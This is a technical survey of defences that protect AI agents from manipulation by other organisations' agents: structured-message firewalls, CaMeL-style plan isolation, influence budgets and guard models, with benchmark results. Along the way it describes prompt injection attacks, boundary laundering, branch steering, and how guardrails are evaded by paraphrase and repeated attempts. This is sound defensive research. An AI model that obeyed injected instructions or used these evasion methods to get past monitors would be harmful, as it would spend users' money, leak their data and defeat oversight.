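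Anonymity is harder to preserve with travel than with files, because the company normally needs the traveller's name to issue a ticket. It can then attach the name to everything it learned earlier in the conversation. Withholding the name until the user accepts an offer still helps, since most companies that give quotes will never receive it. But the gateway also needs a limit on sensitive facts, such as health details, that applies even while the traveller is anonymous.

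A budget also has to cover multiple counterparts together. Suppose the travel company learns about the children and the wheelchair, which leaves 8,000 possible matches, while an insurer learns about the allergy and the diving, which leaves 1,000. Each disclosure is within the limit, but if the two companies share their data, only four people match. A malicious operator could also combine these facts by running two agents under different names.

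A single budget for all counterparts would prevent this, but a few requests for quotes could use it up before the user had booked anything. It is more practical to set one budget for each verified company, covering all its agents, and one shared budget for all agents whose operators the gateway can't verify. Companies known to exchange customer data should also share a budget. The gateway won't detect secret data sharing, so each budget should be small enough that two combined don't identify the traveller.

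## Limiting how incoming messages can steer an agent

The gateway has to act on the travel company's messages to stop the company from talking the assistant into a €2,900 package, because filtering the user's data does little to prevent this. It can try to recognise and block manipulation, or it can remove the free text that carries it and pass on only the terms of the offer.

Detecting malicious messages is easier to set up, because a guard model can read each message and flag the suspicious ones. But an attacker can keep rephrasing a message until it gets through. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes such filters as heuristic, because they make attacks harder but can't guarantee to stop them. A filter strict enough to block every sales pitch would also block much ordinary trade.

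Abdelnabi and colleagues' Language Converter Firewall turns each message from the company into a fixed set of fields, so the assistant never reads the original.

### The permitted language

The firewall needs a separate structured protocol for each domain, which Abdelnabi and colleagues write as

L = (K, V, T)

K is a finite set of permitted keys, such as "price per night". V gives each key either a list of valid values or a type. T sets the constraints on those types, such as a range for a number. The values fall into four categories:

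| Category | Example of a key | What the assistant can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerated | Room type | Standard, superior, deluxe, suite or other |
| Typed | Star rating | A whole number from 1 to 5 |
| Composite | Requested dates | Two valid dates in a set format |
| String | Hotel name | An identifier in place of the name |

The protocols for travel, insurance and real estate have between 112 and 217 keys each, and none holds a general message or request. The company can tell the traveller what it needs only through specific fields, such as a yes-or-no field for whether it needs the passengers' names. Strings are the exception to the closed lists, because nobody can list every hotel and airline in advance.

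### Three steps from message to fields

Each incoming message goes through three steps:

1. A language model receives the message and the permitted language, and writes the message's content as keys and values.
2. A fixed program checks the result. It deletes any key that isn't in K, any value outside the permitted list, and any number or date of the wrong type or range.
3. The program replaces each name with an identifier. The first hotel becomes "hotel_1" and keeps that identifier for the rest of the conversation.

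The gateway stores the names and identifiers in a table. When the assistant replies that it wants hotel_1, the gateway restores the real name before sending the message to the company. The assistant's instructions explain the identifiers so it doesn't waste turns asking for clearer names.

The first step needs a model because a conventional parser would have to cover every way an agent might express a price or date, such as "about 145 euros a night". The model receives only the current message and the permitted language, so each conversion doesn't take more computation as the conversation gets longer. However, the model probably can't interpret a message like "the same room, but ten euros cheaper", because it has no record of the earlier offer.

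### A hotel offer before and after conversion

Abdelnabi and colleagues give the example of a travel agent's reply about a trip to Berlin from 15 to 18 March, which recommends two hotels and then asks for personal details.

| In the company's message | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| The dates of the trip | Two dates |
| The Marriott Potsdamer Platz, a central four-star hotel at €145 a night with breakfast | hotel_1, with its location, rating, price and breakfast in separate fields |
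| The Hampton Inn, a central three-star hotel at €89 | hotel_2, with its location, rating and price in separate fields |
| Praise for the first hotel's spa | Nothing |
| A request for the name of the traveller's employer | Nothing |
| A promise that corporate rates could save 15–20% | Nothing |
| A question about the traveller's typical travel budget | A field indicating that the company needs the budget confirmed |

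The converting model had kept the request for the employer's name, a note about corporate rates and the promised saving. The verifier deleted all three because none had a permitted key. The company's question about what the traveller typically spends became a request to confirm the budget, which prompts an answer about this trip only.

The conversion also has a cost. The spa disappeared, although some travellers would want one.

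### What holds if an attacker manipulates the converting model

The converting model reads hostile text, so an attacker may take control of it. Even then, the assistant receives only permitted keys, permitted values and identifiers. The verifier is ordinary code that rejects any key not on the list, however the message is worded. If a hotel's name contains an instruction, the assistant still receives an identifier such as "hotel_3".

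This guarantee covers the form of a message but not its accuracy. If the model wrote a price of €98 instead of €89, the verifier would accept it, because the value has the right type. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they write that the verifier catches any error or manipulation that survives the first step. The verifier's weakness gives a dishonest company little extra power, since it could have stated the false value itself.

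Manipulation of the converting model could matter more when an honest company forwards text from a dishonest hotel. The hotel's description might lead the model to overstate a rival's price, which the hotel couldn't do just by lying about its own rooms. A gateway could avoid this by converting each offer separately. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, called map-reduce, in which an isolated model processes each document so that a malicious document can't affect how the system reads the others.

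The guarantee also depends on the choice of fields. A structured message is no safer than free text if one of its fields accepts readable prose. AgentSandbox, by Zhang and colleagues, also converts outside content into a structured form. They describe a flight search tool that returns a note telling the assistant to pay an attacker $500. A schema that kept the note as text would deliver that instruction intact. A badly chosen key can do harm even if no field accepts prose. If K included a request for the traveller's full medical history, the company could ask for it through an approved field.

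Long lists are another risk, because a series of permitted values might encode a message. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore caps list length in a similar design.

Finally, the gateway must limit where it restores names. It can safely send a hotel's name back to the company that wrote it. But if it also restored the name in a note to the user's calendar agent, that agent's model would read whatever text the name contained.

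### Learning the permitted language

Claude Sonnet 4 derived the permitted language from example conversations, as it did the abstraction rules. For each domain, it read eight conversations in which the external agent was benign. It identified the kinds of information the two sides exchanged, listed the values it found, and assigned a type where it couldn't list every value.

The rules for abstracting personal data came from both benign and attack conversations, but using attack conversations to build the language would be harmful. A model given them might add keys for things that only attackers request, such as an employer's email address, and the language would then allow those requests. A person can review the language before use, as Abdelnabi and colleagues did to keep the number of string fields low.

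They also tested whether the method works with less example data by regenerating both firewalls' rules from smaller sets. Without firewalls, six of 12 security attacks on GPT-5 succeeded. None succeeded with rules from a single user's conversations, and one succeeded with rules from a quarter of the original data. Twelve attacks are too few for a precise comparison. They also measured only attacks, so the test doesn't show whether a language learned from fewer conversations would lack fields that honest companies need.

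### How many security attacks still succeeded

ConVerse's security attacks are attempts to sell the user something unsuitable, cancel something the user already has, or send harmful emails in the user's name. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the travel attacks on GPT-5 with each combination of filters.

| Filters in use | Security attacks that succeeded | 95% confidence interval | Required parts of the plan completed |
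|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 45–65% | 95.4% |
| Data abstraction only | 30.8% | 22–41% | 98.7% |
| Language conversion only | 1.1% | 0.2–5.9% | 94.5% |
| Both | 3.3% | 1.1–9.2% | 97.0% |

Language conversion clearly provides most of the protection. Out of about 92 attacks, three succeeded with both filters and one with conversion alone. The intervals overlap widely, so the results don't show whether adding abstraction to conversion helps or harms security.

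Abstraction helps on its own, because many of these attacks have to extract information before they can use it. An attacker can't easily cancel an insurance policy if the assistant has no details of it. The all-or-nothing filter adapted from AirGapAgent seems to give a similar benefit. With that filter, 27.3% of security attacks succeeded for two of the four users, compared with 4.5% with both firewalls.

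The protection extended to other models and domains:

| Assistant's model | Travel, no filters | Travel, both filters | Average of three domains, no filters | Average of three domains, both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 3.3% | 60.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 2.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% | 1.2% | 23.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 10.7% | 4.2% |

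Claude Sonnet 4 gained least because it already resisted most of the attacks. Its 4.2% average is slightly above the "under 4%" that Abdelnabi and colleagues report as their overall result. Every model was under 4% only in travel.

In one real estate conversation, an external agent offered a $485,000 house to a user with a budget of $450,000, predicted that prices would rise and said that other buyers were interested. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the user's assistant, accepted the offer without filters. When filters removed the sales talk and passed on the price, size and location, it replied that the house was too expensive and asked for cheaper ones. An independent policy check would also have blocked the purchase, but only at the end, whereas the filters let the assistant reject the offer early and keep looking.

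Utility mostly held up in these runs. With both filters instead of none, the share of the travel plan that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed rose from 78.9% to 91.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 90.3% to 86.9%. Ratings of GPT-5's plans also rose, from 7.7 to 8.3 out of 10. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the assistant works better with fewer distractions. That is plausible, but all of these conversations contained an attack, so part of the gain may come from attacks that failed. A fairer test of whether the filters reduce utility would use honest companies with unusual but legitimate things to say.

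The attackers may also have been weaker than those a gateway would face in real use. In ConVerse, the external agent abandons an attack after the assistant resists it for a few turns. An attacker who knew the permitted fields and kept trying might do better, though only through valid fields.

### Offers that fit the fields but serve the seller

Abdelnabi and colleagues read every security attack that succeeded against both firewalls. About three-quarters were offers that suited the seller better than the user, mostly in insurance. The external agent proposed a real product or an add-on without any persuasive text, and the assistant accepted it. The firewall could not distinguish these offers from useful ones, because an add-on the user needs and one that only raises the price have the same fields.

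On the Berlin trip, this might be €60 of cancellation cover that the traveller never requested. If the total stays under €2,000, the spending limit won't block it either. A rule could require the user's approval for any item outside the original request. The approval message would have to name the item and its price, since a user who sees only a total may not notice the extra.

The other quarter were the assistant's own errors. In one case, the user wanted a manager to know about a period of absence, and the assistant's email to the manager also included details of the holiday. The company had no part in this, so filtering its messages could not have prevented it, but a hook on the email tool might have.

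A dishonest company can still put false values in valid fields, and conversion may make this problem slightly worse. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that a fabricated offer gives the assistant fewer reasons to be suspicious once the sales talk is removed.

### What an agent loses without free text

The strongest evidence on what agents lose by giving up free text comes from Jacob and colleagues. In their design, a quarantined agent reads the untrusted text, and a privileged agent chooses what to do. The privileged agent can receive only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The researchers built agents for three tasks and tested each with and without this restriction.

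| Task and model | What the privileged agent received | Utility, unrestricted | Utility, restricted | Attack success, unrestricted | Attack success, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging a meeting by email, GPT-4o | A list of time slots | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | The type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and the files and lines to inspect | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

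The 0% figures follow from the design, since the types leave no room for an instruction. The utility figures are more informative about where the method can work. Utility didn't fall for arranging a meeting, which is a small negotiation with an outside party, because a list of times holds nearly everything the agent needs from a reply. Bug fixing lost about a third of its successes, because a line number can't convey what the person reporting the bug expected to happen and what happened instead.

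The schema for bug reports was also hard to design. It took considerable testing on a separate set of bugs, and the finished system needed extra models to propose several repair plans and choose between them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar approach for coding assistants, in which a quarantined model reduces outside documentation to a strict description of each function. They expect the assistant to be less useful because it would lose the explanations and code examples.

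Identifiers don't solve this problem. They work for hotel names because the assistant can compare two hotels by price and location without knowing their names. But a coding assistant that received "text_1" instead of an error message would have no information about the error. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most secure in domains with a largely predictable vocabulary, but they don't specify where the boundary lies between those domains and others.

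Negotiation falls in between. Price, dates, deposit and cancellation terms fit into fields, but reasons and exceptions often don't. Suppose a hotel warns that its lift will be out of order until April. If the permitted language has no field for this, the converter drops the warning, and the assistant may book the hotel for a traveller who uses a wheelchair. The gateway could reduce this risk by recording that it left something out and showing the user the original message before payment. This would expose the user to the sales talk, but a person is unlikely to carry out an instruction meant for a model.

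Joint problem-solving is harder still. Two agents trying to work out why a payment failed can't choose their message fields in advance, because it isn't clear at the start what they will need to tell each other. A gateway for such exchanges would have to pass free text and rely on guard models and strict limits on actions.

### Quarantining untrusted text

Some other designs process free text but keep it away from the model that chooses actions. The simplest is the dual LLM pattern, which the developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers only by variable name, as in FIDES, so it never reads them.

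CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this into a complete system. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, CaMeL works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores the value with a tag for tracking it.
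4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their tags against a policy.

For the Berlin trip, the program might request hotels for the dates, extract each price, choose the best-rated hotel that keeps the total under €2,000, and reserve it. An instruction in a hotel's description can't add a step, such as messaging the user's contacts, because the privileged model finished writing the program before any model read the description.

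The description can still affect the result. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) observes that injected text can produce a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. The answer may also determine which part of the program runs next, so an attacker can use false information to send the agent down a harmful path that the plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. For example, if the program includes "if no standard room is free, reserve the suite", a dishonest hotel can get the suite reserved by reporting that its standard rooms are full.

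*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others, running 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. Most of the reduction came from older models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a model might still succeed.

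Every attack that beat the separate CaMeL agents used the same method, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. One agent correctly treated a piece of text as untrusted, but then included that text in its instructions to a second agent. The second agent treated those instructions as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the attacker's text and based its plan on it.

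Multi-CaMeL fixes this by giving each handover one channel for instructions that no tool output has influenced and another for data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. No attacks succeeded against it. The same separation would help the user's own agents pass on a travel company's offer safely.

### Why a fixed plan suits negotiation poorly

CaMeL protects an agent by writing the plan before reading any untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this approach for a booking assistant, and it should work well when the task is to search, compare and reserve. It works less well when the company's replies ought to change the plan. The company might have no room on the 16th and propose splitting the stay between two hotels, or need a deposit by Friday. A program written without such replies in mind has no step for considering them.

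Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks and found that it reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average. Across their experiments, most failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan before it had the data. In some cases, an agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates, and the fixed program continued without detecting the substitution. An assistant with the same weakness might book a room for the wrong nights.

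Common benchmarks may understate this drawback. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, note that only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require an agent to change its plan or policy. A design that can never change its plan can therefore score well. They argue that in practice even harmless errors, such as a missing software component, can stop a fixed plan from finishing.

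Another problem is that Multi-CaMeL assumes a hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from one parent and returns data to it. The travel company's agent isn't the assistant's subordinate, and it makes its own requests. Treating those requests purely as data would be safe, but the assistant needs to act on some of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave exchanges between equals to future work.

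The Language Converter Firewall handles this better because the assistant can make a new plan after every message. If the company proposes other dates, the assistant receives them in a field and can decide whether to accept them. This flexibility makes the guarantee weaker than CaMeL's, which prevents untrusted text from adding any new action. The converter prevents only actions that untrusted text could not cause without free text.

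### Putting a limit on the company's influence

*Trident* (2026) describes a system that allows replanning but limits how much untrusted text can affect it. The paper's example is a caterer's email that contains an invoice and several requests. A plan written before anyone reads the email can't finish the task, because the user's instructions rely on the email for the details.

In Trident, the planning model never reads untrusted text. It can ask a separate model questions whose answers come from a fixed, finite list, and each answer uses up part of an influence budget, β, measured in bits. A yes or no costs one bit, and a choice among four hotels costs two. A second budget, σ, covers signals that an attacker can trigger, such as a failed query. If everything else stays the same, the attacker can choose among at most

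2^(β + σ)

different courses of action. With three bits of answers and no failure signals, that makes eight. The proof doesn't depend on any of the models behaving correctly, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified it.

The limit applies only to the number of possible outcomes, so one of the eight could still be harmful. Trident therefore also checks every action against rules that the attacker can't influence. In the catering example, the payment has to go to an account in the organisation's own records, so the email can affect only which of three approved suppliers receives the money, up to $5,000. On a new benchmark of 45 tasks that require reading untrusted data, Trident completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model. On average, it completed more than any other defence tested, including CaMeL. None of the attacks succeeded when a person could approve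 or refuse unusual actions.

The budget suits tasks that depend on a few small answers, but price negotiations involve many large ones. A price in whole euros from 0 to 2,047 carries 11 bits, so quotes from ten hotels would use 110 bits and allow 2¹¹⁰ possible outcomes, which is too many for the budget to be a useful limit. Sorting prices into four bands would reduce the total to 20 bits, but that still allows about a million outcomes, and the assistant could no longer tell €101 from €149. For a booking like the Berlin trip, it is probably better to let the company send any number of structured offers and rely on the independent policy check to limit the harm from accepting one.

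## Using models to judge the content of messages

Agents need free text to sort out a failed payment or an unusual request, and a gateway can control free text only by reading it. Many rules are also hard to write as code. Code can enforce "spend no more than €2,000" by comparing two numbers, but enforcing "the company may ask only about this trip" requires understanding the company's question. A gateway can use a guard model for this, which is a language model that reads a message alongside a policy and returns a verdict.

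### Rules that depend on the conversation

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, studied the airline policy in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service agents. About two-thirds of the policy's requirements concern the conversation, such as whether the agent offered insurance, or whether the customer confirmed the booking after seeing a full summary. A fixed rule that reads only the tool call can't check these requirements, and one that searches for set phrases fails when customers word their answers differently.

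Kang and colleagues put a second model between the agent and the booking system. Before each call that would change something, this model reads the whole conversation and the policy, then passes the call or blocks it with a note on what is missing. The share of 50 tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guards written as ordinary code raised the share to 52% for GPT-5.4 but lowered it for the other two, because the guards blocked too many legitimate changes. A version of the second model that couldn't see the conversation let no changes through in the 104 runs that called for one.

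When agents from different organisations talk, though, the other side writes much of the conversation. A guard model that needs the dialogue therefore also reads any text a hostile agent has written to influence it. The Data Abstraction Firewall avoided this problem by never reading the company's messages, but it only had to judge the user's own data.

### Agent charters and the control plane

Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, describe a system from Oracle, published in October 2026, that combines guard models with fixed checks. The organisation that runs the application writes an agent charter for each role. The charter sets out the role's purpose, the messages it may send and receive, and the capabilities it may use. The control plane is the configuration that ties these charters to running agents and lists the permitted routes between them. For the travel company's agent,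 the policy might look like this:

| Part of the policy | Possible entry | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | May exchange messages with the assistant, but not with the payments agent | Code |
| Formats | Plain text and JSON | Code |
| Prohibited content types | Passwords, program code | Pattern scanner or classifier |
| Topics | Offers and terms for this trip; no questions about employers or medical history | Guard model |
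| Capabilities | No broadcasting to several agents at once | Code |

MAS-Guard checks each message against two charters, one for what the sender may send and one for what the receiver may accept. The travel company doesn't have to agree to its charter, because the gateway applies it at the boundary.

Blocked routes override allowed ones, and a default covers any route on neither list. Messages on permitted routes still go through the content checks. Owners can start in shadow mode, in which the system records its decisions without applying them. If the checks overrun their time limit (45 seconds in most of the experiments), the current version lets the message through, which looks risky. Microsoft's gateway instead denies requests on failure.

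### Local experts

Agents that developers can instrument also get a local layer called A-Guard, which runs as hooks in the agent's runtime. It contains three experts, each a guard model with its own instructions:

- One reads user messages for attempts to manipulate the agent, and blocks them.
- One reads tool results for text that works as an instruction, and blocks that.
- One reads proposed tool calls and requests confirmation if a call doesn't serve what the user asked for. It skips calls that the developer has marked as read-only.

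All three run on Gemma 4 26B, a different model from the ones the agents use. An automated loop tuned their instructions on 2,200 examples from other benchmarks, with false alarms capped at 1%. They allow the event when they are in doubt.

The tool-call expert judges whether the kind of action fits the task. It doesn't check the recipient or the other values in the call, and its instructions omit the current values. It would therefore treat a payment of €2,900 much like one of €1,900, so the independent policy check is still necessary.

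### Allow, reflect, confirm or block

Each check either finds a violation or doesn't, and the owner's configuration turns a violation into a decision. MAS-Guard has four:

- Allow lets the event go ahead.
- Reflect lets it go ahead but gives the agent feedback, so that it can correct its course.
- Confirm holds the event until the user approves it.
- Block stops it.

When checks disagree, the gateway applies the strictest decision. From strictest to most lenient, the decisions are block, confirm, reflect and allow. A guard model can therefore add a refusal but can't cancel one from another check. If an attacker manipulates it into allowing a message that a route rule forbids, the rule still blocks the message.

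A gateway should send feedback about a violation only to the user's own agents, because Kachuee and colleagues warn that attackers could use guardrail feedback to develop stronger attacks. Blocking a message can also discard legitimate requests. In one test, MAS-Guard blocked an entire message that contained both a user's request for a research summary and a malicious instruction. This stopped the attack, but the user didn't get the summary.

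### Results on six benchmarks

Kachuee and colleagues ran MAS-Guard on six benchmarks and compared it with eight other defences. LlamaFirewall and FIDES are especially useful comparisons. LlamaFirewall is an open-source system that combines a prompt injection classifier, a model that checks whether the agent is still pursuing the user's aim, and a scanner for unsafe code. Their implementation of FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's context by replacing it with references. The table gives attack success for agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra.

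| Benchmark | What the attacks attempt | Attack episodes | No guardrail | LlamaFirewall | FIDES | MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | Spreading hijacking, disruption or disclosure through a group of agents | 1,000 | 24.0% | 22.7% | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| AgentLeak | Extracting sensitive fields from a group of agents | 666 | 23.1% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| TAMAS | Collusion, impersonation and injection within a team | 355 | 7.6% | 5.1% | 8.5% | 2.5% |
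| OmniLeak | Getting database records out through a team of agents | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASB | Getting a single agent to run a malicious tool | 1,270 | 44.6% | 19.6% | 39.3% | 13.2% |
| OverThink | Wasting a single agent's reasoning on a decoy problem | 2,324 | 34.5% | 35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All six | | 6,615 | 27.1% | 22.1% | 8.2% | 4.8% |

Two other acting models gave similar overall results. Attack success fell from 30.6% to 4.2% for Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 30.9% to 8.8% for Grok-4.3.

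A guardrail also had to preserve utility, meaning its score on harmless tasks could not fall below the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for unguarded agents. With GPT-5.6-Terra, unguarded agents scored 50.0% and the threshold was 47.9%. MAS-Guard passed with 48.4% and LlamaFirewall with 48.5%. FIDES failed with 43.3%, mostly because correct answers on OverThink dropped from 81.3% to 49.1%. OverThink questions depend on a retrieved document, which FIDES stopped the planner from reading freely.

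Several other defences reduced attacks but lost much more utility. ToolSafe, a guard model for tool calls, lowered attack success to 10.6% and utility to 40.5%. AgentDoG, which judges an agent's whole record of actions, had 13.0% attack success and 25.5% utility. Simply marking outside text as untrusted did surprisingly well, with 9.0% attack success and 45.1% utility, though nearly all of that gain came from the two single-agent benchmarks.

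These comparisons favour MAS-Guard somewhat. An AI model wrote MAS-Guard's charters for the benchmarks, using the benchmarks' documentation and a separate set of sample cases, whereas LlamaFirewall's scanners are general-purpose. The utility test is also lenient, because unguarded agents failed half of the harmless tasks, and blocking a task that would have failed anyway doesn't lower a guardrail's score. Finally, no simulated user answered requests for confirmation, so every "confirm" worked as a refusal, whereas real users would approve some legitimate actions and some bad ones.

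### What the boundary checks contributed

The overall figure of 4.8% is less informative for a gateway between agents than it looks, because 3,594 of the 6,615 attack episodes involve a single agent. With the same weighting, the combined figure for the four multi-agent benchmarks fell from about 14% to 5%.

Kachuee and colleagues also switched parts of the system on and off. Below, "structural" refers to the checks on routes, formats and capabilities, and "topic" refers to a guard model's comparison of messages with the charters.

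| Checks in use | ACIArena | AgentLeak | TAMAS | ASB | OverThink | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 23.1% | 7.6% | 44.6% | 34.5% | 27.1% |
| Structural only | 22.3% | 22.8% | 7.3% | 44.7% | 33.4% | 26.4% |
| Topic only | 12.0% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 36.6% | 34.6% | 21.7% |
| Structural and topic | 11.1% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 38.9% | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Local experts only | 23.8% | 10.2% | 5.9% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
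| All | 11.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 4.8% |

The local experts accounted for almost all of the improvement on the single-agent benchmarks but added nothing measurable to the boundary checks on the multi-agent ones. Without a hook inside any agent, the boundary checks cut attack success from 24.0% to 11.1% on ACIArena and from 23.1% to 5.0% on AgentLeak.

This is encouraging for anyone who has to deal with opaque agents, but the AgentLeak figure is probably a best case. Each AgentLeak charter listed the fields that the scenario allowed and forbade, much as in the interceptor test that AgentLeak's designers ran. The boundary also included traffic between agents and their tools, which a travel company wouldn't expose. Results also depend on the acting model. With every check on, 26.6% of ACIArena attacks and 17.0% of AgentLeak attacks still succeeded against Grok-4.3.

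In one TAMAS run, an attacker posing as a director widened a task about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The local experts allowed the request, and its format and capabilities were in order, but the guard model's topic check blocked it for exceeding the sender's authority. The guard model also blocked a document request in a harmless AgentLeak run, even though the request contained only permitted fields.

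### Why structural checks barely helped

With structural checks alone, 26.4% of attacks overall succeeded. But the policy check that Safin and colleagues tested, which is also plain code, stopped every unsafe action even when an attacker controlled the reviewing agent.

MAS-Guard's structural checks test whether a type of message may go from a given sender to a given receiver. Most attacks in the benchmarks used permitted routes, valid formats and available tools, so these checks did not reject them. Safin and colleagues instead placed their check at the last step, where it compared the particular action and the data it would access with a list of what was permitted. The result therefore did not depend on the request's route or on how many agents it had fooled.

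The tests also differ. Every attack in the four-agent experiment had to end in a forbidden action, whereas an attack in ACIArena can succeed without one, by adding a private name to an otherwise correct answer. MAS-Guard's structural checks also had little chance to stop attacks on the single-agent benchmarks, because Kachuee and colleagues installed no charter checks for OverThink and turned off capability checks for ASB. An ASB attack succeeds when the agent runs a designated malicious tool, so allowing only the tools each task needs would probably have stopped many of these attacks.

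### How errors add up over many messages

Because attackers can try repeatedly, a detector's error rate per message can look good and still be inadequate for a conversation. If a detector catches 95% of attempts, each independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 20 gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, again independently, the probability that it interrupts a 40-message task at least once is

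1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

The strictest-verdict rule adds to this, because any one check can stop a message. If three such detectors read every message and make independent mistakes, the 33% becomes 70%. Most alarms may also be false. If one message in 1,000 is malicious, 10,000 messages will produce about 10 real alarms and 100 false ones, and a user who has to confirm each one will probably stop reading them.

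Many real detectors are far from 1%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) compares several on BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in otherwise harmless outside text.

| Guardrail | Attacks missed | Harmless texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Model Armor | 94% | 98% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 88% | 88% |
| PIGuard | 15% | 86% |
| Prompt Guard | 13% | 78% |
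| GPT-5.4 mini with a simple prompt | 38% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 mini with a prompt certified to miss at most 20% | 14% | 85% |

Model Armor, the scanner that Google Cloud offers with its gateway, did almost nothing to stop an attacker on this dataset. The better detectors wrongly stopped about one harmless text in seven, so a 40-message task would almost never finish without an interruption.

The last row comes from Jawad and colleagues' method. A program searches for instructions that let as many harmless texts through as possible, and keeps a candidate only if a statistical test on separate examples shows that it misses no more than a chosen share of attacks. The guarantee holds with 90% confidence for future attacks of the same kind as the examples, but it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

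### Whether attempts are independent

The two calculations above probably overstate the attacker's chance of success, because variations on one attack tend to fail together. Jawad and colleagues let an attacker submit up to 100 variants of each attack to GPT-4o mini as the guard. With a prompt certified to miss at most 10%, the guard missed 2% of single attacks. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, but the measured rate stayed at or below 7%. With two prompts from ordinary optimisation methods, the attacker's success rate reached 80%, after 40 tries for one prompt and 100 for the other.

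The certified prompt achieved that robustness but passed only 58% of harmless texts. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, show the same pattern on a larger scale. In a test where the model operated a graphical interface, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts were independent, success by the 200th would be nearly certain. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker less than the simple formula suggests, but they still help a great deal. An attacker who changes approach between attempts should come closer to the formula's prediction than one who only varies the wording.

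False alarms are unlikely to be independent either. If a detector tends to flag medical terms, it will repeatedly interrupt a traveller with a health condition but not most other travellers. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but a few users get nearly all of them.

### Attackers who adapt to the guard

Most tests of guardrails use a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can learn from each refusal. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 suggest that guardrails can fail when an attacker rewords a request, splits it over several turns, or includes text aimed at the guard model itself. Much of this evidence comes from people or programs trying to get forbidden content out of a chatbot, so it applies only indirectly to an AI travel agent trying to obtain a medication list.

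Guard models can be sensitive to wording even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a model paraphrase chatbot replies, then gave the paraphrases to six open guard models. Among replies that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. For replies confidently rated safe, the figure was below 1%. The errors therefore mostly risked letting unsafe replies through, though the figures for unsafe replies seem to be based on few examples, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly. Training the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score cut the average reversal rate by 45% to 81%.

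Rewording can also weaken an attack. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a program swapped synonyms into 1,440 attacks for up to 20 rounds each to make them less similar to a library of known attacks. Of the reworded attacks, 16.1% got past the library, 3.3% also got past a guard model, and 1.4% worked on the target. The unmodified attacks had succeeded 4.9% of the time. However, the program adapted the attacks only to the library, and a stronger attacker would try to defeat the guard model as well.

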